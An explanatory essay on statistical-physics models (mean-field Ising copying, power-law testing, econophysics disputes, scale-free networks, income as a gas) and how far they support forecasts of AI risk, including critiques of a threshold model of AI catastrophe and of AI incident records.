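# How far to trust physics-style models of complex systems when forecasting AI risk

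## What physics-style models are and what they can predict

Statistical physics derives the behaviour of a large body, such as a gas or a magnet, from simple rules about its many parts. Since the 1970s some physicists have applied its mathematics to systems made of people, and lately to systems made of AI models. A physics-style model uses this mathematics to explain a large system by simple rules for its many interacting parts. Econophysics applies such models to markets, income and wealth, while sociophysics covers opinions, votes and other collective behaviour. In AI, researchers have begun to use the same tools to describe groups of language models that influence one another, abrupt changes during training, and the point at which a chatbot's answers turn harmful. Some of this work includes forecasts, and people who set policy or run AI systems have to decide how far to trust them.

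### A model of copying

A small model contains most of the ideas needed. In it, each person in a large group chooses between two options, A and B. A choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and m is the average over everyone. So m is 1 if everyone chooses A, 0 if the group splits evenly, and 0.2 if 60% choose A. Physicists call a number like m, which summarises the state of the whole system, an order parameter.

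Now give everyone the same rule. Each person looks at m and chooses A with probability

P(A) = ½[1 + tanh(Jm/T)].

Here J is the strength of copying and T the amount of randomness in people's choices. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and passes through zero with a slope of 1. When the crowd splits evenly, the rule amounts to a coin toss. When the crowd leans towards A, so does each person, and the lean is stronger if J is large or T is small. After everyone has chosen again, the new average is P(A) minus P(B), which works out as tanh(Jm/T). The group stops changing when the new average equals the old one:

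m = tanh(Jm/T).

This is the mean-field form of the Ising model, which Ernst Ising and his adviser Wilhelm Lenz invented for magnets. In a magnet, the "people" are atomic spins that point up or down, and T is the temperature. "Mean-field" means that each unit responds to the average of all the units rather than to its few neighbours. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, credits this simplification to Pierre Curie and Pierre Weiss.

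When J/T = 0.5, a group that starts at 60 to 40 for A has m = 0.2. Since tanh(0.1) is about 0.1, the next split is 55 to 45, and the one after that is 52.5 to 47.5. The lean keeps halving toward an even split, and every other starting point ends there too. When J/T = 1.5, the same group moves to 65, 71 and then 77 percent for A, and settles at 93 percent. If it had started at 60 to 40 for B, it would have settled at 93 percent for B. An even split still solves the equation, but the slightest lean moves the group away from it.

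The change comes at J/T = 1. *Magnetisation and mean field theory in the Ising model* (2021) solves the equation by plotting the straight line m and the curve tanh(Jm/T) and finding where they cross. The curve's slope at zero is J/T. If that slope is 1 or less, the curve is flatter than the line everywhere else, so the two meet only at zero. If the slope is more than 1, they also meet at two other points, one for each option.

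| J/T | m (size of the lean) | Final split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 to 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 to 50 |
| 1.01 | 0.17 | 59 to 41 |
| 1.05 | 0.37 | 69 to 31 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 93 to 7 |

A phase transition is a sharp change in the state of a large system when a condition passes a critical value. In this transition, the order parameter rises from zero very steeply but without a jump. Kadanoff derives that, just past the threshold, it grows as the square root of the distance from the threshold. Physicists call the point where such a continuous change happens a critical point.

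The same model also produces real jumps when something outside the group pushes it. With an outside push h, the equation becomes m = tanh(Jm/T + h). Suppose J/T is 1.5, 93 percent of the group holds B, and the push towards A slowly increases. Support for A rises only to 21 percent as h approaches 0.21. At that point the B-leaning solution disappears and the group moves to 96 percent for A. If the push is then removed, the group settles at 93 percent for A, and only a push of 0.21 in the opposite direction brings it back. A threshold like this, beyond which a system moves to another state and does not easily return, is called a tipping point.

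The model has two defects that matter later. First, phase transitions strictly occur only in infinite systems. In a finite group, especially one as small as 50, the change around the threshold is more gradual. Second, the mean-field approximation can be wrong. If units form a line and each copies only the two beside it, mean-field theory still predicts agreement above a threshold, but Kadanoff points out that such a line never reaches overall agreement, because any single break cuts it in two. So whether a threshold exists can depend on which units copy which.

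### Universality and the step outside physics

The main reason to expect a model of magnets to work on voters is universality, the finding that very different systems can behave alike near a critical point because most details stop mattering.

Physicists discovered this universality after mean-field theory made a wrong prediction. The theory gives the square root just mentioned, an exponent of 1/2. When E. A. Guggenheim compared seven fluids in 1945, he found that the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrank near the critical point with an exponent of about 1/3 in all of them. Kadanoff's later essay *Theories of Matter* (2010) reports identical critical behaviour in the liquid-gas transition, magnets with a single preferred axis and the full Ising model, in which spins interact with their neighbours rather than with an average. Kenneth Wilson's theory of around 1970 explained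 why. It replaces each block of neighbouring spins with one summary spin, then repeats the process on the summaries. Most details of the original forces fade with each round, leaving chiefly the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter.

In *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007) defend using physics-style models to study people. They concede that the usual complaint, that such models are too simple to describe any real situation, is mostly well grounded. But they reply that large-scale behaviour often does not depend on small-scale details, so a crude model of the individual may be enough.

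The reply is incomplete because physicists first measured the exponents and found that they matched, and the theory then explained the match. The same conclusion about a social system requires the same measurement. Jhun, Palacios and Weatherall (2017) reviewed the evidence for stock market crashes in *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?* and found no such match. The exponents for 1987 and 1997 lie within 5 percent of each other, but the one for 1929 differs substantially, and 88 years of Dow Jones data show no preferred value. They still defend the crash model as an explanation, but without matching exponents, its users can't ignore the details as physicists do.

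A better argument, at least for the two-state model, comes from economics. Economists commonly assume that people pick the option with the highest value to them, and they treat the part of that value they can't observe as random. Under a standard assumption about the random part, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(known value / amount of randomness). If the known value of A is Jm and that of B is −Jm, so that agreeing with the crowd is worth something, the copying rule above follows exactly. Didier Sornette works through this equivalence in *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014). It makes the rule a reasonable guess about people, but data are needed to test whether they follow it and to estimate J.

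### Markets, opinions and language models

Castellano and colleagues recall that the regularity of birth rates and crime statistics impressed nineteenth-century thinkers, and probably helped lead Maxwell and Boltzmann to stop tracking single particles and describe gases statistically. Wolfgang Weidlich became the first physicist to model opinions in 1971, and Serge Galam and colleagues introduced the Ising model to the field in 1982. Galam told the science writer Rachel Brazil that the reception was hostile and that a faculty head had confiscated an early paper to stop its publication (*The physics of public opinion*, 2020).

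By 2007 the field's problem was instead that it had many models and very little data. Castellano and colleagues wrote in their review of "vague plausibility arguments, with no direct connection to measurable facts". Data have since become plentiful. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Opinion dynamics*, describe how a fringe interest became an active branch of physics, but they still list connecting data and models more closely among its unfinished tasks.

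Econophysics began with the huge records of trades that computers had made available. These records did not fit the standard theory, in which price changes follow a bell curve. By one calculation that Jhun and colleagues quote, the odds of the market fall of 31 August 1998 were one in 20 million under the standard models. The field's name comes from a talk that Eugene Stanley of Boston University gave in Kolkata in 1995, according to Roehner's *Fifteen years of econophysics* (2010). Stanley's group proposed that large numbers of people "might conform to analogs of the scaling laws" that hold for inanimate matter. Victor Yakovenko's encyclopedia article *Econophysics, Statistical Mechanics Approach to* (2007) notes that nobody is applying Newton's laws to humans, and that the subject could be considered a branch of applied probability.

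Language models let researchers measure the copying rule directly. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, showed each agent a list of the other agents' opinions and asked it to choose between two options, with no reason to prefer either. For most of the ten models tested, the answers closely followed the tanh curve, with a "majority force" β in place of J/T. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit. In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while agents running Claude 3 Haiku never did. The force also weakened as groups grew, which set a critical group size of about 30 for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o. These models are old, but the method also works for newer ones. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, fitted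 the same curve, with an added term for each model's own bias, to nine models and a hundred pairs of opposed opinions.

### Four kinds of claim

People who use these models make claims of four kinds, and a good record with one kind tells little about the others.

A pattern claim holds that data follow a stated regularity. Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues, in *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*, examined every trade on the three major US stock markets in 1994 and 1995. They found that large price changes follow a power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, with a tail exponent of about 3. In plain terms, the chance of a move more than twice as large is about an eighth. (Showing that data really follow a power law is harder than it looks.)

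A mechanism claim is a claim that a particular process produces the regularity. In the crash model that Anders Johansen, Olivier Ledoit and Sornette proposed, and that Jhun and colleagues study, the process is imitation, with traders copying their neighbours until many of them sell at once. A pattern is weak evidence for any one process, since several can produce the same pattern. Roehner complains that the many stock market models presented at econophysics conferences all reproduce the basic features of price movements, and that nobody can choose between them without testable predictions. Universality makes this problem worse, because we can't infer the details of a process from a pattern that doesn't depend on them.

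A threshold claim is a claim that behaviour changes when a measurable quantity passes a stated value. In Galam's model, people discuss an issue in small groups. Everyone in a group adopts the majority opinion, and a tie goes to the opinion that suits the group's shared prejudice. In a group of four, the favoured opinion therefore needs only two supporters to win. If 30 percent of the population hold that opinion, support rises to about 35 percent after one round, but if 20 percent hold it, support falls to 18 percent. The threshold is just above 23 percent. Someone could be right that people follow local majorities and still have this number badly wrong. Brazil notes that in Galam's own model, a 2 percent edge in stubborn supporters lowers the threshold to about 17 percent.

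A threshold can also hold while its explanation is in dispute. De Marzo and colleagues attribute the critical group size of AI agents to the social side of the task, and report that the models showed no major difference in simple counting tests as lists grew longer. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to perception, the step in which a model turns a long list of peers into a count. It points out that the copying equation alone allows agreement at any group size once β is above 1, so the limit has to come from whatever makes β fall. The dispute matters in practice because, if perception is the cause, giving each agent a tally instead of a list should lift the limit.

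A timing claim holds that an event will happen by or around a stated date or step. For example, the crash model's price formula includes the most probable time of the crash. Predicting a date from a threshold also requires knowing how fast the system is approaching it. Galam expects opinion to settle in fewer than ten rounds of discussion, but a round could last from a few days to two weeks, so ten rounds might take anywhere from one month to more than four.

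### What counts as a prediction

The econophysicists Di Matteo and Aste (2007) wrote in their editorial *No Worries* that the ultimate ground for rejecting a theory must be its predictive power, along with its ability to reduce complex behaviour to a few simple laws. A prediction should meet three conditions to count for or against a theory. First, its author should have published it before the outcome was known, since otherwise nobody can tell how many failed forecasts went unpublished. Second, it should be specific enough to fail, such as a forecast of a fall of a stated size before a stated date. "A crash will come" can never be proved wrong because it has no deadline. Third, somebody should have compared it with a simple baseline forecast, such as "no change" or "the usual outcome".

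Much of what is called prediction is retrodiction, which means fitting a model to events whose outcome its author already knew. Retrodiction can help expose bad models, because a model that cannot match the past is probably wrong. But a match is easy to get. The crash formula has seven adjustable numbers, including the crash date, and its creators built in oscillations because they had seen prices oscillate before crashes. Finding oscillations in those same crashes is therefore a very weak test of the formula.

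An out-of-sample test uses data that played no part in building or tuning the model, so it is harder to pass. *The Power (Law) of Indian Markets* found a tail exponent close to 3 in a market whose data were not used to derive the original law. De Marzo and colleagues ran a similar test on AI agents. They used their fitted curves to compute which populations should stay stuck on an opinion against their own bias. They then drew 20 opinion pairs at random for each model and started new simulations with 95 percent of agents on the disfavoured side. The computed boundary correctly separated the populations that stayed from those that went back. This is good evidence for a threshold claim about simulated agents under that prompt, but the test did not cover agents with memories and real tasks.

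The baseline is the condition people most often forget. For the 2018 US midterm elections, the psychologist Mirta Galesic, who works on Ising-type opinion models, asked people how their social circle would vote as well as how they would vote themselves. Brazil reports that her forecast gave the Democrats a 9-point lead, close to the actual 8.6, while the usual question about people's own vote gave 12. The comparison shows how much the method added in this one election, though the gain came from a better survey question and not from an Ising-type model.

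For rare events the comparison needs a scoring rule, because always forecasting "no crash" will be right nearly every time. A common choice is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. Suppose a crash comes in one month out of 50. A baseline that gives 2 percent every month scores 0.0196. A model that gives 50 percent in five of those months, including the crash month, and zero in the rest scores 0.025. That is worse than the baseline, though the model's author will probably say it predicted the crash. If the model had given 20 percent in the same five months, it would have scored 0.016 and beaten the baseline.

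## Testing whether a power law is real

Power laws matter in risk forecasting because they seem to let forecasters use small accidents to estimate the chance of large ones. Someone who knows how often losses of $1 million and $10 million occur can extend the curve to $10 billion, even if nobody has lost that much. The estimate depends heavily on the tail exponent. If the chance of exceeding a size x falls as x to the power −3, an event ten times larger is 1,000 times rarer, but with a power of −2 it is only 100 times rarer. For an event a thousand times larger, the two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000.

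### Why a straight line proves little

Suppose that above some size x_min, the chance that an event is at least as large as x is

P(x) = (x/x_min)^−a,

where a is the tail exponent. Taking logarithms gives log P(x) = −a log x + a constant. On a log-log plot, where each step along either axis multiplies the quantity by ten, this is a straight line with slope −a. Researchers used to plot their data this way and announce a power law if the line looked straight enough, as Holme (2019) recalls in *Rare and everywhere*.

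Other distributions look straight too. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 100 numbers each from a power law, an exponential distribution and a lognormal, which is the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve. All three samples looked roughly straight. Yet the power law and the lognormal from that exercise have very different implications for events larger than any in the samples:

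| Event size, in multiples of x_min | Chance under the power law | Chance under the lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 12 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 72,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 36 million |

Fitting a straight line to the points causes a further error. When Clauset and colleagues fitted a line to a histogram of 10,000 numbers drawn from a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5, they estimated the exponent at about 0.4. The usual error bars did not reveal the mistake.

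### The procedure of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman

Their alternative begins by estimating the exponent with maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. For n events of sizes x₁ to xₙ, all at or above x_min, that value is

a = n / [ln(x₁/x_min) + ln(x₂/x_min) + … + ln(xₙ/x_min)],

with a standard error of about a/√n. (Clauset and colleagues report a + 1, the exponent of the probability density, so anyone comparing figures has to subtract 1 from theirs.) Suppose 50 accidents give a = 2. The standard error is 0.28, and the 95 percent range runs from about 1.45 to 2.55. An accident 100 times the minimum size then has a chance somewhere between 1 in 800 and 1 in 130,000. Fifty is also roughly the smallest sample from which Clauset and colleagues would trust an estimate.

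The formula needs a value for x_min, the cut-off above which the power law applies, because few real quantities follow a power law down to their smallest values. Setting the cut-off too low includes events that don't belong to the power law, while setting it too high discards good data. For each possible cut-off, the procedure finds the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and the fitted one. It then keeps the cut-off for which this gap is smallest. This worked well in a deliberately hard test by Clauset and colleagues, with about 1,000 events above the cut-off.

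The formula returns an exponent for any data, so the fit may still be bad. To check, Clauset and colleagues draw about 2,500 artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fit a new power law to each one and measure the gap between the data and the fit. The p-value is the share of artificial sets that fit worse than the real data. If it is 0.1 or less, they reject the power law. A high value is much less informative, especially for small samples. In their tests, samples of 100 or fewer observations drawn from lognormal and exponential distributions typically passed as well.

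The last step compares the power law with other distributions, especially the lognormal. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the data's probabilities under the two distributions, then checks whether chance alone could explain the difference. Solar flares show why this step is necessary. They pass the previous test with a p-value of 1.00, but a power law that bends downward at the largest sizes fits them clearly better. Shalizi later objected on the blog Three-Toed Sloth (2012) to people who use the distribution of solar flares to predict mega-disasters. Shalizi argued that their scenarios need a pure power law in the tail, and that with such weak support for one, "you don't really have empirical evidence for your scenarios".

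Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that earlier researchers had suspected of following power laws. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test. The seven that failed included earthquakes, forest fires and the wealth of the richest Americans. Only one data set, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, fitted a power law well and had no plausible alternative. The lognormal distribution was almost impossible to rule out as an alternative to the power law.

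Wars and terrorist attacks are the data sets closest in kind to AI catastrophes, and a power law and a lognormal are both plausible fits to each. The war data also show how extrapolating a power law can give impossible results. They cover 115 wars between 1816 and 1980 and give battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring countries. Seventy of the wars lie above the cut-off of 2.1, with a tail exponent of 0.7. If the power law continued indefinitely, about one in 375 wars above the cut-off would kill more people than the warring countries contain. The curve must bend before that point, but 70 wars are too few to show where.

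### Two market laws that held up

The roughly cubic tail of stock returns rests on far more data. Gopikrishnan and colleagues used 40 million five-minute price changes from the 1,000 largest companies, and divided each change by that company's usual volatility. They found a tail exponent of 3.1 for rises and 2.84 for falls, over a range from 2 to 100 standard deviations. Their estimation method gave the right answer on artificial data with a cubic tail and with an exponential one. The exponent was also about 3 for price changes over intervals of up to two hours, and in 13 years of data on the S&P 500 index. The later Indian result, in *The Power (Law) of Indian Markets*, was a fairly hard test because earlier work had reported an exponential tail there.

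Markets have calm and volatile periods, so 40 million price changes amount to far fewer independent observations. The evidence is still strong enough to reject an older and more famous power law. In 1963 Benoit Mandelbrot proposed that price changes follow a stable distribution, one that keeps its shape when many changes are added together, so monthly returns would look like hourly returns on a larger scale. Every stable distribution except the bell curve has a tail exponent below 2 and therefore an infinite variance, but the measured exponent is near 3, which implies a finite variance. Mandelbrot was right that large moves are much more common than a bell curve predicts, but his proposal overestimates their frequency. It implies that a move ten times larger is less than 100 times rarer, when the measured figure is about 1,000.

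A good record for returns does not carry over to other market quantities. Stanley's group reported a tail exponent of about 1.5 for the size of trades. Rácz, Eisler and Kertész (2008) applied an improved estimator to the 1,000 most liquid stocks on the New York Stock Exchange over the same period and estimated it at about 2.0.

The square-root law of market impact has passed the most demanding test of all. It concerns how far a large order moves the price:

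price move = c × σ × √(Q/V).

Here Q is the size of the order, V the day's trading volume, σ the day's volatility and c a constant for each stock. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. Like the scaling laws that link a language model's error to its size, this formula relates two measurable quantities, so researchers can test it without waiting for rare events.

Physicists disagreed about whether the exponent in the price impact law is exactly 1/2 for every stock or varies between stocks. Earlier studies mostly relied on small samples of trades from particular hedge funds. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used the trading records of every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They treated each unbroken run of purchases or sales by one account as a single large order. Across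 2,299 stock histories, the exponent averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. To check whether the true exponent was slightly below 1/2, they simulated markets with an exponent of exactly 1/2 and measured it the same way. The simulations also averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062, so the estimation method explains the shortfall and limited data explains most of the spread. When they measured the exponent for each of 1,293 active traders, the average was 0.493. The result covers only one exchange, but few claims in social science have been tested this precisely.

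### The dispute over scale-free networks

Scale-free networks have a weaker record. A network is usually called scale-free if the number of links per node follows a power law. In 1999, Barabási and Albert reported this pattern in three networks and explained it by preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. According to Holme, many papers had claimed further examples within a few years.

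In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) ran the statistical procedure on 928 networks. Only 4 percent met their strictest standard, and 49 percent failed the loosest. The lognormal fitted better than the power law in 48 percent of networks and worse in 12 percent, with the rest undecided. This comparison favored the power law, because it used only the part of each distribution where the power law fitted best.

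The main reply disputes the definition of a power law. In *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) argue that real processes are too noisy to produce a pure power law. They allow P(k) = ℓ(k)k^−a, where k is the number of links and ℓ(k) is any factor that varies too slowly to change the tail exponent in the limit of very large k. They call a network power-law if three different estimators all give a tail exponent below 4, a cutoff they admit is arbitrary. Of the undirected networks they examined, 49 percent meet this standard.

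Two other replies concern network size. *A Bayesian model for sparse graphs with flexible degree distribution* (2018) points out that a network model can be scale-free by construction and still fail the strict test, because its networks approach a power law only as they grow. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) uses a method from the physics of critical points to check whether the distributions in random samples of a network's nodes change with sample size as scaling theory requires. It finds that they do in many networks.

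Holme sees two camps, one studying an ideal of infinite size and the other studying actual networks. Both can be right, but forecasters need results that hold for finite systems. Under the looser definition, the distribution can take any shape up to an arbitrarily large size, and Voitalov and colleagues themselves explain that no hypothesis test can then decide whether finite data come from a power law. A claim that no finite record can contradict also can't provide the probability of a particular large event. Theorems about infinite networks may not hold for real ones. According to one of the best-known, epidemics on some scale-free networks have no threshold, so even a barely contagious disease can spread widely, but Holme notes that this is true only for infinite networks.

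### A power law does not reveal its cause

In a 2012 *Science* article, Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter gave a general reason why even a well-tested power law is weak evidence of what produced it. Adding up many independent heavy-tailed quantities generally gives a power law, much as adding up milder ones gives a bell curve. They also wrote that the overwhelming majority of reported power laws had failed statistical testing. The Overcoming Bias post *Rah Power Laws* objected that this misdescribes the results of Clauset and colleagues. The objection is fair, since 17 of the 24 data sets passed, but it doesn't affect the argument about causes.

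The economist Blake LeBaron showed in 2001 that a process without a power law can produce data that appear to follow one. In LeBaron's model, each price change is drawn from a bell curve whose width drifts over days, weeks and longer periods. With settings that suit a century of Dow Jones returns, the model produces tail exponents between about 3.0 and 3.3, but the apparent power law would vanish in an infinitely long sample.

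The journal printed replies alongside the paper. Stanley and Plerou (2001), in *Scaling and universality in economics*, examined how far those two ideas apply to economic systems compared with physical ones. Mandelbrot (2001), in *Stochastic volatility, power laws and long memory*, reviewed the merits and pitfalls of power-law models since antiquity. The best evidence on the physicists' side is that exponents near 3 keep turning up in different markets, as expected under universality. But LeBaron's process would produce the same pattern if volatility behaves alike in those markets. A bank can estimate how often prices move by ten standard deviations without settling the dispute, since both descriptions fit the observed range, but the dispute matters if the bank wants to extrapolate far beyond that range or prevent crashes by removing their cause.

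Better data can sometimes rule out a proposed cause. Two leading theories derive the square-root law from the way traders split large orders into small ones. One predicts that a stock's impact exponent equals the tail exponent of its order sizes minus 1. The other replaces order size with the number of pieces per order. Both tail exponents are typically around 1.5, so both theories correctly predict an impact exponent of about 0.5 for a typical stock. The theories also predict that the impact exponent should differ between stocks, but Sato and Kanazawa found no correlation between the predicted and measured values and rejected both theories. One of these was the work of Gabaix, Gopikrishnan, Plerou and Stanley, several of whom had discovered the cubic law. A follow-up on the same data, *The "double" square-root law* (2025), favours an explanation in the mechanics of trading itself. Economists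 have broader objections to physicists' mechanisms, but this test shows that a proposed mechanism must predict how a pattern varies as well as its average.

### AI catastrophe as a tail event

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, applies the mathematics of extreme events to AI. The model has a control parameter with a critical value. Perrier doesn't specify the parameter, but suggests computing power, a system's degree of agency or the strength of attacks on its safeguards. Below the critical value, the AI system stays in a safe state and there is no loss. Above it, the system jumps to another state, and the loss depends on how far that state is from the safe one. Perrier concludes that the largest losses follow something like a power law, and that keeping the parameter away from its critical value would limit the risk of catastrophe.

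The derivation combines two assumptions that conflict. Let d be the distance by which the parameter exceeds its critical value. Perrier's theorem holds that a loss greater than y occurs when d exceeds some margin, and that this margin shrinks to zero as y grows. That requires losses to be enormous just past the threshold. In Perrier's working example, however, the new state grows as the square root of d. If the loss is the square of the state, it grows in proportion to d, so a larger loss needs a larger margin. The distribution of losses then has the same shape as the distribution of the parameter beyond the threshold, so the losses have a power-law tail only if the parameter is assumed to have one.

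Perrier also allows a version in which the state blows up at the threshold, which does produce a power law from almost any distribution of the parameter. If the loss is 1/d, where d is the distance past the threshold, it exceeds y whenever d is less than 1/y. Because that band is narrow, the chance of landing in it is roughly proportional to 1/y, which gives a tail exponent of 1. But in this version a system that has barely crossed the threshold does more damage than one far beyond it, and the damage has no upper limit. Perrier offers no evidence that any AI system behaves this way. The paper contains no data and cites the "dearth of empirical data on AI risk".

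Extreme-value theory does not itself assume a heavy tail. Its standard formula for losses above a high threshold, the generalised Pareto distribution, has a shape parameter ξ. A positive ξ means a power law with tail exponent 1/ξ, zero means an exponential tail, and a negative value means that losses have a maximum. An analyst can therefore estimate ξ from the data instead of assuming a power law, but for AI this depends on what data exist.

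### What AI incident records can show

No one seems to have published a power-law fit to the severity of AI incidents yet, partly because of how people collect the records. The AI Incident Database relies on contributors to submit media reports. It held 962 incidents in March 2025, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), and it includes alleged harms and near misses without a strict definition of harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes how the OECD's monitor uses language models to pick out incidents from clusters of news articles.

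*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names reporting bias as a key limitation of incident collections. This bias can change a tail exponent substantially. Suppose the true exponent is 2, and the chance that a newspaper covers an incident grows as the square root of the incident's size. The published incidents will then have an exponent of 1.5, so an event 100 times larger will look 1,000 times rarer when it is 10,000 times rarer. The bias disappears for incidents so large that every one makes the news, but few incidents are that large. Companies can also bias the record in the other direction by keeping serious failures private.

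Severity is harder to test, because fitting a power law requires numerical sizes and most AI incident records have only grades. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates incidents on ten dimensions of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses about 1,500 of these incidents, treats the ratings as ordinal, meaning that they rank incidents without showing how much worse one is than another. Suppose each grade has a tenth as many incidents as the grade below. The tail exponent is 1 if each grade is ten times as harmful as the last and 3.3 if each is twice as harmful, and the ratings are consistent with both. Virkar and Clauset (2012) adapted the power-law test to binned data, with some loss of precision, but their method requires bins with numerical edges, such as losses of $1 million to $10 million.

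There are also very few severe cases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles, of which 96 percent were rated negligible or minor, leaving three for estimating the tail. The rating seemed to reflect regulatory or social impact more than physical injury.

Even sparse data can put a rough upper limit on how often disasters happen. If none of 1,500 comparable incidents was a catastrophe, the share of catastrophes among such incidents is probably below 1 in 500, at 95 percent confidence. This limit applies only if future incidents come from similar systems in similar uses and the records don't leave out the worst cases. Neither is a safe assumption while AI agents are taking on new kinds of work. Better records would help with the second condition, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends using established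 injury scales together with the serious-incident reports that the EU's AI Act requires. If companies had to report the deaths, injuries and money lost in every case above a stated size, researchers could apply the procedure of Clauset and colleagues to the data.

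## Checking the mechanism: the objections of economists

Even when a power law passes every statistical test, what produced it may remain unknown. Economists object to physics-style models mostly on this point. Their best-known critique came from Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod, four economists who liked the field, had worked alongside the physicists, and had doubts about standard economic theory.

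### Complaints from sympathetic economists

Gallegati, Keen and colleagues (2006), in *Worrying trends in econophysics*, credit physicists with real discoveries in finance, where data are plentiful. One concerns portfolio theory, in which investors spread their money according to how each pair of stocks moves together. Five hundred stocks make about 125,000 pairs, and physicists showed that the usual estimates of their correlations are very unreliable.

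The four economists thought that physicists didn't know what economists had already done, resisted rigorous statistics, expected universal regularities in too many areas of economic life, and explained their findings with unsuitable models.

The history of econophysics supports the complaint about ignorance. In 1986 the sociologist John Angle published a model in which people randomly win wealth from one another. Three physicists published an equivalent model in 1998, and few econophysicists knew of Angle's until Lux pointed it out in 2005. *Colloquium: Statistical mechanics of money, wealth, and income* (Yakovenko and Rosser, 2009) recounts this history and adds that econophysicists also rediscovered a 1953 result by the economist David Champernowne on how random percentage growth produces a power law.

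The statistical complaint is mostly that physicists read power laws off straight lines on log-log plots. In *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, the physicist Joseph McCauley replies that no careful analysis makes this mistake. He also defends physicists for avoiding economists' methods. He says economists choose an equation first and then adjust its parameters until it fits, while his group starts from histograms of price changes and works back to an equation. But he also warns that many different equations can fit the same finite data. An equation derived from a histogram therefore still needs formal tests against rival equations.

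McCauley largely agrees with the critics about universality. McCauley writes that physicists often expect universal exponents where nobody has shown that a critical point exists, and that tail exponents in financial markets range from roughly 2 to 7. The cubic law has held up well for stocks in the United States and India. If other markets have other exponents, the law is still a useful regularity of stock markets, but it isn't universal.

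Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who trained as a statistical physicist, found all four complaints fair and thought they didn't go far enough. In *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?* (2007), Shalizi blames the theory of critical points for physicists' belief that details don't matter. Shalizi's example is the minority game, in which players repeatedly choose 0 or 1 and whoever is in the minority wins. Each player has a few look-up tables that list what to choose after each possible run of recent results, and uses the table that would have done best so far. Physicists derived many results from this game and applied them to financial markets. But psychologists and experimental economists had studied how people choose in competitive situations and found nothing like look-up tables, and nobody had shown that the difference was harmless.

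### Money as a gas

The complaint about unsuitable models mainly concerns models in which people exchange money as gas molecules exchange energy. In *Statistical mechanics of money*, Drăgulescu and Yakovenko (2000) gave every simulated person the same amount, say $1,000. They repeatedly picked two people at random, made one the winner, and moved some money from the loser to the winner. If the loser couldn't pay, no money moved. After many rounds, the money was very unequally distributed, although nobody had an advantage.

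To see why, suppose three people share three coins, which they can divide in ten ways. A given person has no coins in four of them, one coin in three, two coins in two, and all three coins in one. If every transfer is as likely as its reverse, all ten divisions become equally common in the long run, so each person is more often poor than rich.

For a large group, let P(m) be the density of people who hold an amount m. An exchange takes two people with m and m′ to m − Δ and m′ + Δ. The distribution stops changing when as many pairs move one way as the other. If each transfer is as likely as its reverse, this requires

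P(m) P(m′) = P(m − Δ) P(m′ + Δ).

The product on each side can therefore depend only on the pair's total, which the exchange leaves unchanged. Only an exponential function behaves like this, and so

P(m) = (1/T) e^(−m/T).

T is the average amount of money per person and corresponds to temperature in physics. Under this distribution, 63 percent of people have less than the average, the richest tenth hold 33 percent of the money, and the poorest half hold 15 percent. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything), is exactly 0.5.

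Drăgulescu and Yakovenko got the same curve when they changed how much money moved in each exchange, and again when they simulated firms that borrowed capital, hired workers and sold products. This looks like an ideal result for a physicist, because the details of trade don't affect the curve.

The shape of the curve does depend on how much the loser pays, however. Suppose each loser pays a third of what they have. Someone with $900 pays $300 to someone with $300, and both now have $600. If the second person then loses to the first, they hand back only $200, so the reverse exchange doesn't restore the starting point. Under this rule hardly anyone ends up near zero, and the curve is no longer exponential. Yakovenko and Rosser prefer the original rule because shops charge rich and poor customers the same price, but they concede that there is no fundamental reason for exchanges in an economy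 to be reversible, as that rule requires.

### How well the curve fits incomes

Yakovenko and Rosser report that nobody had been able to obtain bank balances, the obvious data for a test, so physicists used incomes instead. In US tax returns for 1997, the exponential fitted the lower 97 percent, up to about $120,000 a year, while the top 3 percent followed a power law. When the researchers divided incomes by each year's value of T, the lower parts of the distributions for 1983 to 2001 all fell on one curve. Ludwig and Yakovenko extended the analysis to 2018 in *Physics-inspired analysis of the two-class income distribution* (2021) and still found an exponential for more than 90 percent of people. *Exponential Structure of Income Inequality* (2016) reports the same shape for low and middle incomes in 67 countries.

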